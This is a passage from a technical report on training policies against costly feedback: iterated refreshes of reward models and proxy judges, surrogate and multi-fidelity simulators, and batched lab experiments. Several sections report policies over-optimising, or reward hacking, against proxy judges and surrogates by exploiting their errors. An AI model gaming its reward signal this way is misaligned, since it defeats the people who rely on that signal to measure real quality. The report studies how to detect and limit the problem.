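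They also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons to its original 30,000 or so. Each added comparison paired an answer showing one of the bad habits with an answer free of them. A policy trained on the new reward model still over-optimised, mostly through different habits. The old reward model's scores had helped to choose the preferred answers in the added pairs, so the experiment tests a fix for known faults and provides little evidence about the effect of fresh expert judgements.

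Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) report in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that fresh judgements help. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 questions, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again. A gold model supplied the labels. The models were tiny by current standards (410 million parameters for the policy and 70 or 160 million for the reward models), but most results cover eight random seeds.

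After the first round, gold scores collapsed once the policy had drifted about 200 nats. By the fourth, they stayed positive even at high drift. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained at the end. Three choices mattered to different degrees:

- Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked clearly better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample.
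- Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often never recovered.
- Averaging the reward models from successive rounds added little, though it helped more with the larger reward models.

### Ye and Benton's loop

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the judge only picked the better of two answers. Ye and Benton had the expert write a detailed critique of each answer as well as a score, and tested how few of these evaluations a training run needs. Their loop trains the policy on a proxy, has the expert score a few of the policy's answers, and stops when those scores have clearly fallen. It then collects new feedback on the current policy's answers, updates the proxy and resumes training.

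They used the loop on two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B learned to write the short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for an AI alignment research project and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The plan had to be specific enough to carry out within about a week. This task used about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing. In both tasks, the proxy judge was the same model as the policy.

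The upper benchmark, training directly on the expert's scores, was worth 39 points for stories and 18 for experiment plans. Ye and Benton measure every other method by the share of that improvement it achieves:

performance gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score).

The simplest baseline gave the proxy judge the expert's grading instructions and trained on the judge's scores. Even with regular expert checks to find the peak, it recovered only 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points).

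| Method | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy judge with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Improving the task instructions without training the policy | 0% | 25% |
| Refreshed rubrics for the proxy judge | up to 35%, 50 times fewer expert scores | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned proxy judge, small batches | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned proxy judge, large batches | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

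**Prompting.** A strong language model read ten answers with critiques from both the expert and the proxy, then wrote a rubric to bring the proxy's grading closer to the expert's. For stories, the rubrics beat the baseline, but almost all of the gain came in the first round. For experiment plans, they did no better than the original grading instructions. Showing the proxy five complete examples of expert grading led to faster over-optimisation than using rubrics. Giving each story topic its own examples worked as well as rubrics but used about 5,000 expert scores, and this approach did not help with experiment plans.

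Most of the prompting budget went to choosing and checking proxies. Writing one story rubric took ten critiques. The loop wrote 20 rubrics at a time, compared them using 800 scored stories, and kept the best three. It then used another 100 scores for a check after every 50 training steps. Four comparisons of that size would take 3,200 scores, but the whole four-round run used only about 3,000 because the method reused scores from earlier checks. At $50 per score or critique, one 800-story comparison would cost $40,000 and the critiques for one rubric $500.

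Choosing which answers the expert critiqued did not help either. Ye and Benton tried selecting answers on which the proxy's repeated grades varied most, and answers on which the proxy and expert disagreed most about relative quality. Neither method produced better-aligned rubrics than selecting answers at random. Two rubrics written from the same critiques differed more than the averages for the selection methods did, so chance variation in the writing probably hid any benefit. A rubric can also incorporate only five or ten full critiques, which limits how much the selection can matter.

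With fine-tuning, the proxy learned to reproduce the expert's whole critique and then the score. Training on only a few examples made it agree with the expert less than before, so the first batch had to be large. For stories, the smallest configuration started with 3,000 expert critiques and added 1,500 after every 500 training steps. The largest started with 20,000 and added 10,000 after every 800 steps. The smaller configurations fell short mainly because training became unstable in later rounds. Ye and Benton think better training settings might prevent this.

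In another version, the proxy was given the expert's critique without the score, used it to write its own assessment, and then learned to produce such assessments without the critique. This worked as well as copying the full critiques with scores, using the same amount of data, so the expert's scores were unnecessary.

### Why written feedback lasted longer

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy to predict the expert's score directly, using as many judgements as the largest setting but none of the critiques. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. Each refresh restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but it quickly fell again. Proxies trained on written critiques were much more robust, even in the smallest setting, which started with less than a sixth of the data. In this experiment, buying critiques would have been better than buying bare scores even if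 each critique had cost six times as much.

A score from 0 to 100 can carry at most 6.7 bits of information, and less in practice because the expert's scores for the same story varied by 4 or 5 points. A critique can also identify the scene that fails and explain why. A proxy trained only on scores can predict them well by relying on any feature that good stories happen to share, such as a rich vocabulary, and the policy will soon exaggerate that feature. If the proxy has learned to examine the plot before scoring, the policy can get an undeserved high score only if the proxy misjudges the plot too.

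That explanation is plausible but untested. The proxy trained on critiques also wrote out its reasoning before each score, while the other produced a number directly, so some of the advantage may come from reasoning at the time of judging. Having both proxies reason, but training only one on the expert's critiques, would separate the two effects.

Human experts may also give less useful feedback than the AI models that stood in for them. A language model writes long, orderly critiques that another language model can easily imitate, and it critiques the thousandth story as carefully as the first. Ye and Benton ran each method with only one or two random seeds, on two tasks. Differences between methods were large compared with the variation they saw, but runs with identical data still differed noticeably. The 80% and 100% figures are so far rough guides to what a team with human experts could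 expect.

### Predicting whether a proxy will help

A developer would like to know whether a proxy is good enough before training on it. Ye and Benton derive a measure from what one small training step does to the expert's average score, J. Suppose the step changes each answer's probability in proportion to its proxy advantage A_pr, the proxy's score minus its average for that question:

Δπ(y | x) ≈ η π(y | x) A_pr(x, y),

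where η is the step size. The change in J is the sum of each answer's change in probability times its expert score R_exp:

ΔJ ≈ E_x[ Σ_y Δπ(y | x) R_exp(x, y) ] ≈ η E[ R_exp A_pr ].

The proxy advantages for a question average zero, so subtracting the expert's average for that question from R_exp changes nothing. This gives

ΔJ ≈ η E[ A_exp A_pr ],

where A_exp is the expert advantage. Dividing by the standard deviations for each question turns the product into a correlation, and averaging over questions gives the advantage correlation:

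ρ = E_x[ E_y[A_exp A_pr] / (σ_exp σ_pr) ].

Suppose the expert gives four memos 80, 70, 60 and 50, and the proxy gives them 70, 80, 50 and 60. The expert advantages are 15, 5, −5 and −15, and the proxy advantages are 5, 15, −15 and −5. Their average product is 75 and both variances are 125, so ρ = 75/125 = 0.6.

A higher correlation was a useful guide for choosing between similar proxies, such as two rubrics. But the expert's scores sometimes fell while the correlation was positive, which can happen in several ways.

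The average correlation over questions can be positive even when training is expected to lower the expert's score. Suppose ρ is 0.8 on a question where the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 2, and −0.2 on one where the standard deviation is 10. The average correlation is 0.3. If the algorithm scales proxy advantages to the same spread on both questions, as many do, the expected change in the expert's score is proportional to 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4.

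The correlation also describes only the policy's current answers. In the example with padded memos, it starts at 0.95 and drops to 0.03 by the second row of the table, where the expert's score is near its peak. A sample of 100 memos at the start would have less than a one-in-ten chance of containing a padded one, so the developer would probably not see the problem then, when a warning would be most useful.

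Real training steps are also larger and less precise than the derivation assumes, because changing a network to favour one answer changes many others. Ye and Benton compared predicted and actual progress and found that the predictions were usually too optimistic, often predicting improvement while the expert's scores were falling. They suggest that scores can fall much faster than they rise, because rambling, invented facts or incoherence can suddenly ruin an answer.

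Measuring the correlation accurately takes about 1,000 expert scores. A developer with a total of 1,000 would have nothing left for training.

### A refresh schedule for 5,000 expert scores

With 5,000 expert scores, which would cost $250,000 at $50 each, the developer can afford several rounds. Gao and colleagues calculate the benefit of dividing a total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each:

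R_RL = d (α − β log d + β log k).

The extra gain from k rounds is βd log k, which is 0.69βd for two rounds, 1.10βd for three and 1.39βd for four. The formula assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that distances add up from round to round. With a fixed budget, more rounds mean fewer new scores in each, so the real benefit levels off sooner than the formula suggests.

One reasonable schedule, assuming that the expert writes a short critique with each score, is as follows.

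| Batch | Answers to judge | Expert scores | Total for training the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random answers from the starting policy | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 300 from each of three checkpoints of the first run | 900 | 3,900 |
| 3 | 200 from each of three checkpoints of the second run | 600 | 4,500 |
| 4 | 100 from each of three checkpoints of the third run | 300 | |
| 5 | New answers from the chosen policy | 200 | |

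A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy. The first batch is the same size as the smallest one that Ye and Benton fine-tuned on successfully. Batches 2 and 3 show which checkpoint was best and supply new training data, including answers that the previous proxy overrated. Before the second and third runs, the developer retrains the proxy on all the data so far and restarts the policy from its original version, which Wolf and colleagues' results support. The developer uses batch 4 to pick the final policy and batch 5 to test it on new answers, because the policy with the best of several noisy average scores is likely to look better than it is.

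If expert scores vary between memos with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average of 300 scores has a standard error of 0.9 points and an average of 100 has a standard error of 1.5. We can then reliably detect a difference between two checkpoints of about 2.5 points or more in batch 2, and about 4 points or more in batch 4. Using the same questions for every checkpoint would make smaller differences detectable in both batches.

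Restarting uses extra computing to save expert time. When Ye and Benton restarted training with the proxies from their story experiments, new policies recovered the whole gap with the proxies from rounds 2 and 3, but not with the proxy from round 1, which had been trained only on the starting policy's answers. The new run should not go on much longer than the earlier ones. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a repaired reward for a simulated glucose-monitoring task led to worse behaviour when policies trained on it for many more steps than the repair had covered. If computing is expensive, continuing from the best checkpoint is a reasonable alternative, provided the expert's scores had not begun to fall.

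### When the scores arrive late

The schedule needs only five batches because the developer saves the checkpoints and sends them to the expert together. Stopping for a separate check at each of the nine checkpoints, and then for each refresh, would take 13 batches. If each batch takes a week, the developer waits five weeks instead of 13.

A late critique still describes its memo correctly, so it is still good training data for the proxy, but it doesn't cover habits the policy has picked up since the memo was written. If the policy keeps training during the week, it may over-optimise against the current proxy before the new one is ready. If an earlier checkpoint was saved, the developer can return to it and lose only the computing time.

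Using late scores to update the policy directly is riskier. Most of the evidence comes from systems that generate answers while they train, so the policy learns from answers that an earlier version of it produced. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), allowing older answers slowed early training. *COPC* (2026) reports that most of the methods it compared collapsed late in training on a search task, while its own correction for old data kept the gains at a delay of 64 steps. With the method in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% as the delay between synchronisations grew from 8 to 128 updates.

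A policy that makes 300 updates a day would make 2,100 in the week it takes to get the expert's scores, more than 16 times the longest delay in these experiments. With a delay that long, the developer should use the scores to retrain the proxy, or pause the policy's updates until the scores arrive.

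## Cutting the number of expensive simulation runs

The actions of an agent that controls a fluid can't be judged until a solver has calculated how the fluid responds. The solver divides the space around an object into thousands of small cells and calculates the flow in each cell at every short time step. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs this calculation for every action the agent tries.

Rabault, Kuchta and colleagues (2018) were the first to control a simulated flow with deep reinforcement learning, in *Artificial Neural Networks trained through Deep Reinforcement Learning discover control strategies*. They simulated a two-dimensional flow past a cylinder, which sheds swirls from alternate sides. *Discovering Active Flow Control strategies*, a short summary of the work, reports that drag fell by around 8% and that the fluid simulation took over 95% of the computing time. Even a learning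 algorithm that took no time would therefore have shortened the run by less than 5%.

In *SINDy-RL* (2024), Zolman, Fasel and colleagues report run times for a similar task, in which the agent rotates the cylinder to reduce drag. One policy update used 4,000 actions and took over four hours, or about 3.6 seconds per action. Their standard method trained on 100,000 actions, or more than 100 hours for one policy. This is an easy flow, and *A review on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Mechanics* (2019) lists three-dimensional flows and faster, more realistic ones as open problems. Zolman and colleagues also cite researchers who trained a plasma controller for a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, in simulation before using it on the real machine.

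Suppose training takes 100,000 episodes and each episode takes 10 minutes on one processor core. That is 1,000,000 core-minutes, or nearly two years on one core. At an assumed 5 cents per core-hour, it costs only about $830, so the delay is a bigger problem than the bill. But if each episode takes 10 hours on 100 cores, the bill is $5 million, the same as for 100,000 of the lawyer's judgements.

### Parallel runs

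The first remedy is to run many simulations at once. Rabault and Kuhnle (2019) did this for the cylinder in *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning strategies of Flow Control through a multi-environment approach*. With 100 cores, the 1,000,000 core-minutes take about a week. Parallel runs shorten the wait but don't reduce the total computing needed.

Running episodes in parallel also saves only a limited amount of time. If the policy trains on 100,000 episodes and updates after every 100, it makes 1,000 updates. At 10 minutes per update, training takes about a week, even with 10,000 cores. Larger batches would use more cores, but the policy would get fewer updates from the same number of episodes.

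Shorter stretches of simulation are one way round this. *Parallel bootstrap-based on-policy deep reinforcement learning for continuous fluid flow control applications* (2023) proposes updating from parts of episodes and estimating the rest of the reward:

R ≈ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(T−1) r_T + γ^T V(s_T),

where T is the number of steps in the stretch, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and V(s_T) is the learned estimate of the reward still to come. Every step in the batch then comes from the current policy. With massively parallel collection, that is otherwise hard to guarantee. The price is some dependence on V, which is inaccurate early in training.

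### A coarser solver

Most solvers have a setting for resolution. Doubling the width of the cells in a two-dimensional flow cuts their number to a quarter and usually allows time steps twice as long, so the run needs about an eighth of the computation. In three dimensions it needs about a sixteenth. In two dimensions, the 10-minute episode would take 75 seconds, and the 100,000 episodes would take 125,000 core-minutes.

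A policy trained in the coarse solver may fail in the fine one, and it is hard to predict whether it will. Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, trained walking robots in a simulator with longer time steps, simpler collision shapes and fewer solver iterations, then tested them in a more accurate one. A four-legged robot walked as well as it did with the best methods they tried, but a humanoid on rough ground did poorly in half of the runs.

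The size of the mismatch between the training and target environments doesn't reliably predict how well a policy will transfer. In *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025), a one-legged robot trained under normal gravity did better under doubled gravity than under halved gravity, when each result was compared with training on a small amount of data from the target environment.

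However, testing the coarse policy for twenty episodes in the fine solver takes only 200 core-minutes. If the policy does well, the developer hardly needs the fine solver for training. If it does badly, it may still be a better starting point than an untrained policy. The 2026 experiments started from a briefly pretrained policy because exploring from scratch with so little accurate data was difficult.

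### Surrogate simulators and the break-even sum

A surrogate simulator is a fast model that stands in for a slow solver. The developer records solver runs and fits a model, such as a neural network, to predict the next state from the current state and action. The agent then trains in the surrogate. For example, fitting the surrogate might take 5,000 solver runs, and each surrogate episode might then take 0.01 core-minutes.

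| Plan | Solver runs | Surrogate episodes | Core-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver only | 100,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Surrogate fitted once | 5,000 | 100,000 | 51,000 |
| Ten refreshes of 500 solver runs each | 10,000 | 100,000 | 101,000 |
| The same, with the policy restarted after each refresh | 10,000 | 1,100,000 | 111,000 |

In the second row, the surrogate cuts compute by a factor of nearly 20, before counting any refresh runs. Solver runs still account for 98% of the remaining compute, so a faster surrogate would save almost nothing more. Collecting fresh solver data halves that factor, while restarting the policy adds very little compute.

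In general, the surrogate is worth building if

nC + Mc + F < NC,

where N is the number of episodes that training in the solver would take, C the cost of each, n the number of solver runs behind the surrogate, M the number of surrogate episodes, c the cost of each, and F the cost of fitting. With the figures in the second row and negligible F, n could rise to 99,900 before the surrogate lost its advantage. But if ordinary training needed only 3,000 episodes, the 5,000 runs for fitting would already cost more than doing without.

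Pretraining an agent on a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the simulator, can reduce the number of simulator runs it needs. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models* (Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li, 2026) tests this on a simulated call centre with two kinds of customer and four staff. Every half hour, the agent decides who answers calls and who does back-office work, and it loses points for long waits, abandoned calls, overworked staff and unfinished tasks. Training in the simulator alone took about 80 runs, or 116 seconds. After 10 seconds of pretraining on the surrogate, the agent needed fewer than five simulator runs.

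Ghasemloo and colleagues call this a fourfold saving, including the 27 seconds it took to fit the surrogate, but 116 seconds against at least 37 is closer to threefold. Neither ratio appears to include the 200 simulator runs that supplied the surrogate's training data. At 1.45 seconds each, those runs took about 290 seconds, more than twice as long as training the agent directly.

The surrogate is more worthwhile if the developer has to train repeatedly. Ghasemloo and colleagues changed the reward and trained again, which took 208 seconds in the simulator and 90 seconds with the same surrogate. Saving 118 seconds each time makes up for the time spent collecting the original data and fitting the surrogate by the third retraining, or immediately if the simulation runs are left over from an earlier training job. The surrogate could be reused because it predicted waiting times and other outcomes,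 from which any new reward can be calculated, rather than only the old reward.

The retrained agent needed 55 simulator runs after pretraining, up from fewer than five. One likely reason is that the surrogate's error for waiting times, typically about 1, mattered more under the second reward. The first reward penalized waits above 2 and 4, but the second had much larger penalties, some starting at 1.

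### Which runs to fit the surrogate on

The 5,000 solver runs can cover the possible states evenly or follow agents as they act. Even coverage means choosing states with a formula, such as a Sobol sequence, which spreads points more uniformly than random sampling does. *Building surrogate models using trajectories of agents trained by Reinforcement Learning* (Cestero, Quartulli and Restelli, 2025) compares the two approaches with 100,000 recorded steps per method. The agents were an expert trained on the task, one that acted at random, and an explorer trained to visit the widest possible variety of states.

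They tested each surrogate on data from all the sampling methods and scored its one-step predictions by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. MountainCar has two state variables and CartPole has four, while HalfCheetah and Ant, which are simulated running robots, have many more.

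| Source of the data | MountainCar | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol sequence | 0.9995 | 0.98 | below −1 | below −1 |
| Expert | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Random agent | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Explorer | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Expert and random agent | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| All three agents | 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Covering the space evenly worked best on the two small tasks but failed completely on the robots, because most combinations of joint positions and speeds in a large space never occur in practice. An expert alone covers too little. For example, on CartPole it keeps a pole balanced with tiny movements, so its records contain almost nothing about a falling pole. Adding the explorer improved the mixture on every task.

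These scores measure single predictions, and nobody trained a policy in the surrogates. Cestero and colleagues warn that errors may compound and turn the predictions into pure noise after a few steps. A surrogate with an R² of 0.57 would be a poor basis for training over hundreds of steps. The test data also included the evenly spread states, so errors in states that no agent would visit lowered a surrogate's score.

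Training the surrogate on runs from an expert policy also poses a practical difficulty, because a developer who already had such a policy would not need the surrogate to train one. The obvious substitute is to start with runs from random and exploring agents, then add runs from the policy as it improves.

### Learning in a model that improves with the policy

Model-based reinforcement learning builds that cycle into training. One approach uses the model for planning. At each step, the controller tries many sequences of actions in the model, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the resulting state. Zolman and colleagues cite work that controls a tokamak with this kind of planning. Their own method, SINDy-RL, uses the model as a practice environment instead:

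1. Collect some solver data with a simple policy, such as random movements.
2. Fit a model of the environment to all the data so far.
3. Train the policy in the model for a fixed number of updates.
4. Run the policy in the solver, add the results to the data, and return to step 2.

The model is a short equation. The developer lists candidate terms, for example 1, x, u, x², xu and u² for a state x and an action u, and the algorithm finds the weighted sum that best predicts the next state:

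minimise ‖Y − Θ(X)Ξ‖² + R(Ξ).

Here Y holds the recorded next states, Θ(X) holds the values of the candidate terms, and Ξ holds the weights. R penalises complicated equations. The algorithm repeatedly drops terms with small weights and refits the rest, which might leave an equation such as x_next = 0.95x + 0.1u. A small amount of data can be enough to estimate so few weights. Zolman and colleagues fit many such equations to different samples of the data and use the median of each weight.

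Training on the cylinder began with 3,000 actions in the solver and added 200 after every 25 policy updates. The agent observed only the sideways force on the cylinder and how fast that force was changing, so a second equation had to predict the drag. A policy update took 12 seconds in the model, compared with over four hours in the solver.

The best SINDy-RL agent reduced drag by 8.7% after 4,600 solver actions, while the best agent trained entirely in the solver reduced it by 8.9% after 100,000. At the stated speeds, the SINDy-RL agent took roughly 4.6 hours of solver time and 40 minutes of practice in the model, compared with more than 100 hours for the other agent. SINDy-RL needed 50 times fewer interactions on a swimming robot and 100 times fewer on swinging a pendulum upright. On the pendulum, it also did much better than two methods that modelled the environment with neural networks,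 which would probably have needed far more data.

However, the 8.7% comes from the best of 20 agents, and training all 20 at 4,600 solver actions each takes 92,000 actions. After 13,000 solver actions each, the better half of the agents beat the best one trained in the solver, and some reduced drag by 11%, but the worst quarter did poorly. A developer who can train only one agent should expect a smaller saving.

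The method is also better suited to environments described by few variables. With v variables, there are (v + 1)(v + 2)/2 candidate terms up to degree two. The cylinder model has three variables and therefore 10 candidates, while 1,000 variables would give about 500,000. *Interpretable and Efficient Data-driven Discovery and Control of Distributed Systems* (2024) identifies this poor scaling as an open weakness of SINDy-RL. Zolman and colleagues suggest first compressing the state into a few numbers, which works only if those numbers capture what the agent needs.

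### Mixing cheap and accurate runs

In the methods described so far, a fast, less accurate simulator replaces the accurate one for most of training, so the fast simulator's errors affect the policy. Multi-fidelity policy gradients, the method in both papers by Liu and colleagues, use fast runs only to reduce the noise in the results of accurate runs.

At each update, the policy runs a few episodes in the accurate simulator. The algorithm repeats each one in a faster, less accurate simulator, with the same starting state and the same random numbers for choosing actions. It also runs many more independent episodes in the faster simulator.

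Suppose the accurate episodes average 52 points, their twins average 60, and the independent cheap episodes average 55. The twins did 5 points better than usual, so the shared starting states and random numbers were probably favourable. If 80% of such luck carries over to the accurate simulator, the corrected estimate is

52 − 0.8 × (60 − 55) = 48.

The algorithm applies this correction to the quantity whose gradient determines the policy update. As with AI judges and expert scores, a constant bias in the low-fidelity simulator cancels out, and the benefit depends on the square of the correlation ρ between the low- and high-fidelity simulators. *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2022) earlier used the same idea to estimate the value of individual actions.

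Even a cheap simulator with its reward reversed can help, although an agent trained directly in it would learn the opposite of the task.

In the 2025 experiments, Liu and colleagues allowed 100 high-fidelity simulation steps per update and up to 100 times as many low-fidelity steps. Gravity or friction in the high-fidelity simulator was 0.5 to 5 times its value in the low-fidelity one. On the two tasks where low-fidelity data was harmless or useful, the method beat training on high-fidelity data alone in all eight settings with a factor between 0.5 and 2. At a factor of 5, the correlation and the benefit both nearly vanished.

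The multi-fidelity method seldom performed much worse than training on accurate data alone. Its final performance was less than half that baseline in two of 39 settings, compared with 13 for training only in the low-fidelity simulator, 4 for PAR and 12 for DARC. PAR and DARC train on low-fidelity data after adjusting its rewards. They often gained more than the multi-fidelity method when the low-fidelity simulator closely matched the accurate one.

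The 2025 method used an old and simple learning algorithm. In 2026, Liu and colleagues adapted it to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Simply substituting PPO often made the estimates noisier, sometimes by a factor of more than 1,000. Over a long episode the twins drift apart, and one robot may fall while the other keeps walking. The new version therefore resets the low-fidelity twin to the accurate simulator's recorded state at regular intervals. It also ignores the low-fidelity data whenever the correlation could plausibly be zero or the correction fails to reduce the variance. The resets can introduce a small bias, because the independent low-fidelity episodes are not reset.

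On the hardest task, the humanoid on rough ground, the new method with each of the three smallest amounts of accurate data matched or exceeded PPO trained on 16 times as much. It beat PPO in 14 of 16 combinations of task and data budget and was never clearly worse. In a test on a physical robot arm with only four real episodes per update, success at picking up a cube rose from 40% to 92%, compared with 55% for PPO without the less accurate data. Both robot simulators in the walking tests were fast, so these factors measure savings in accurate data, not in hours of running a slow solver.

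When cheap runs are not free, the developer has to divide the budget. Liu and colleagues use

ν = max{ 1, √( (w_high / w_low) × ρ² / (1 − ρ²) ) },

where ν is the number of cheap runs per accurate run, including the twin, and w_high and w_low are the costs of the two kinds of run. Suppose an accurate run costs 10 core-minutes, a coarse one costs 0.1, and the budget is 1,000 core-minutes per update. With ρ = 0.8, ν is 13.3, which gives about 88 accurate runs and 1,180 coarse ones. In theory, the resulting estimate is as precise as one from 216 accurate runs, when the budget would have bought only 100. With ρ = 0.3 it is worth just 103.

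The multi-fidelity method therefore saves a factor of about two, far less than the surrogate's factor of 20. The saving can be larger when ordinary training collapses for lack of data, as it did for the humanoid. The multi-fidelity method is safer when the low-fidelity simulator may be inaccurate, while a surrogate is better when the budget rules out any training in the solver.

### How a policy exploits a surrogate's errors

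A policy can over-optimise against a surrogate just as it can against a reward model. If a fitted equation gives negative drag at rotation speeds that nobody simulated, the policy will learn to spin the cylinder at those speeds.

A surrogate's errors can make the selected policy look better than it is, even if they don't favour any particular behaviour. If 1,000 policies all reduce drag by 5%, and the surrogate's predictions for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best-looking policy will have a predicted reduction of about 11.5%, on average.

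Early surrogates are the easiest to exploit. Zolman and colleagues found that their models could quickly diverge from the real dynamics, especially early in training, and give misleading rewards. On the cylinder, the first equation for drag gave impossible values across a wide region, which shrank as the policy's own runs added data. On the pendulum, the first model slightly misplaced the upright balance point because the solver data contained few states near it. The model was accurate enough for the task by the 25th refit.

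Rerunning the trained policy in the solver reveals errors in the surrogate's predictions. If the surrogate predicts a 12% reduction in drag and the solver gives 4%, most of the predicted improvement comes from surrogate error. If the surrogate also overestimates the drag reduction from random movements by 8 points, it is inaccurate in general. If it is accurate for random movements but not for the trained policy, and the gap widens as training continues, the policy is exploiting its errors. To find where the surrogate and solver diverge, the developer can replay the solver run's actions in the surrogate from the same starting state and compare the two runs step by step, as Zolman and colleagues did to check their models.

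Short rollouts limit how far errors can build up. Suppose each surrogate step adds an error of 0.1% of a variable's normal range, and the dynamics enlarge existing errors by 5% per step. After H steps the error is

0.1% × (1.05^H − 1) / 0.05,

which is 3.3% after 20 steps and 261% after 100. The developer can therefore start surrogate episodes from states that the solver has recorded, run each for about 20 steps, and use the value estimate V for the rest. Errors in V then matter more, so 20 steps may be better than two.

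Another safeguard is to stop an episode when it leaves the range of plausible states, as Zolman and colleagues do. If every step carries a penalty, such as one for drag, the agent can improve its score by leaving that range early and avoiding the remaining penalties. The penalty for leaving should therefore be larger than the penalties the agent would receive by staying.

The developer can also penalise uncertainty. With several surrogates fitted to different samples of the data, the policy trains on

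average predicted reward − λ × (standard deviation of the predictions),

where λ sets the degree of caution. Suppose five surrogates predict drag reductions of 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10% for one policy, and 2, 5, 14, 19 and 20% for another. The second has the higher average, 12% against 9%. With λ = 1, the scores become 4.7 and 8.4, and the first policy wins. Zolman and colleagues calculated this kind of uncertainty but used it only to inspect their models, so their results do not show how much the penalty would help. Like an average of several reward models, the penalty misses errors that all the surrogates share, such as those caused by leaving out a term that the physics requires.

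New solver data also corrects shared mistakes, provided the runs come from the current policy, which goes where the surrogate overestimates the reward. A developer with 5,000 solver runs should save some for after the first fit. One reasonable division is 2,000 runs for the first surrogate, ten refreshes of 200 runs each, and 1,000 runs to finish training the policy in the solver. That takes 50,000 core-minutes, the same as fitting the surrogate once with all 5,000 runs. In the last stage, the policy no longer gains reward from the surrogate's errors, but it can still learn to exploit differences between the solver and the real flow, and rerunning it in the same solver will not reveal those differences.

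## Planning training around slow laboratory experiments

A laboratory test measures the real system, so its result doesn't depend on a solver's approximations. But the result can take weeks, repeating the test gives a different number, and sometimes there is no result. In drug discovery, an example given by Chaudhari and colleagues, software can list billions of candidate molecules. Confirming that one of them can be made, binds to its target and isn't toxic takes weeks of laboratory work and thousands of dollars, so at $5,000 a molecule, a $50,000 budget covers only ten.

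Other tests are far cheaper. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues, from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, looked for better recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. The best earlier recipe cost $1,676 a litre, or about 3 cents for the ingredients of a 20-microlitre reaction, not counting plates and machines.

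Cheap tests can still be slow. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science. In the work it announced, six rounds of experiments took six months, although each reaction usually needed 20 hours in an incubator. Most of the six months must have gone on other work, such as preparing reagents, running dozens of plates and improving the process.

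### Noise and missing results

Smith and colleagues used plates with 384 wells. Each plate held 78 recipes, with four wells per recipe, along with controls and samples of known concentration. At first, the standard deviation between wells with the same recipe could exceed 40% of their average. The team diluted some stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and the typical figure fell to 17%. Achieving the same precision by repetition alone would have taken about (40/17)² ≈ 5.5 times as many wells.

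Even at 17%, the average of four wells has a standard error of 8.5%, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 12%, so a recipe that is truly 10% better will often look worse.

Every plate needs the same reference recipe, because repeating a recipe within one plate doesn't reveal errors that affect the whole plate, such as a weak batch of reagent or a longer incubation. Suppose the reference yields 0.50 grams per litre on the first plate and 0.40 on the second. If the second plate lowers all yields in proportion, a new recipe that yields 0.46 there would have yielded 0.575 on the first plate, which is better than a recipe that yielded 0.55 on the first plate.

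If chemists can't synthesize a molecule, nobody learns how well it binds, and recording a zero would teach the predictor that similar molecules bind badly. The developer should record the failure separately and use it to predict which molecules can be made. Mistakes in the design of an experiment need the same care. GPT-5 once made a unit conversion error that left every well on a plate with only glucose and ribose, and none produced any protein.

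### Working in rounds

Because results arrive in batches, training has to alternate between the laboratory and the computer:

1. Test a varied first batch of designs.
2. Fit a predictor to all the results so far. It should give an uncertainty as well as a score.
3. Generate a large number of candidates, for example by training a policy on the predicted scores.
4. Use an acquisition rule to choose a varied batch.
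5. Test the batch, add the results to the data and return to step 2.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes much the same cycle in self-driving laboratories, where automated equipment runs the experiments and an algorithm chooses the next ones. Reinforcement learning fits into step 3, and each new batch of experiments has to test the policy's latest proposals because the policy may have over-optimised against the predictor.

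A common predictor is a Gaussian process, which estimates a design's score from the results for similar designs and is less certain when those designs are less similar. Protein engineers often combine a pretrained protein model with a small regression fitted to their own measurements. *Feedback-Calibrated Protein Optimization with Batch-Aligned Tail Arbitration* (2026) describes EVOLVEpro as an example of this approach. The paper's own method also uses each round's results to adjust how the predictions guide the choice of the next batch.

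Bayesian optimisation uses a predictor and an acquisition rule to choose which designs to test. Plain screening tests designs from a list, often at random, without a predictor.

### Expected improvement

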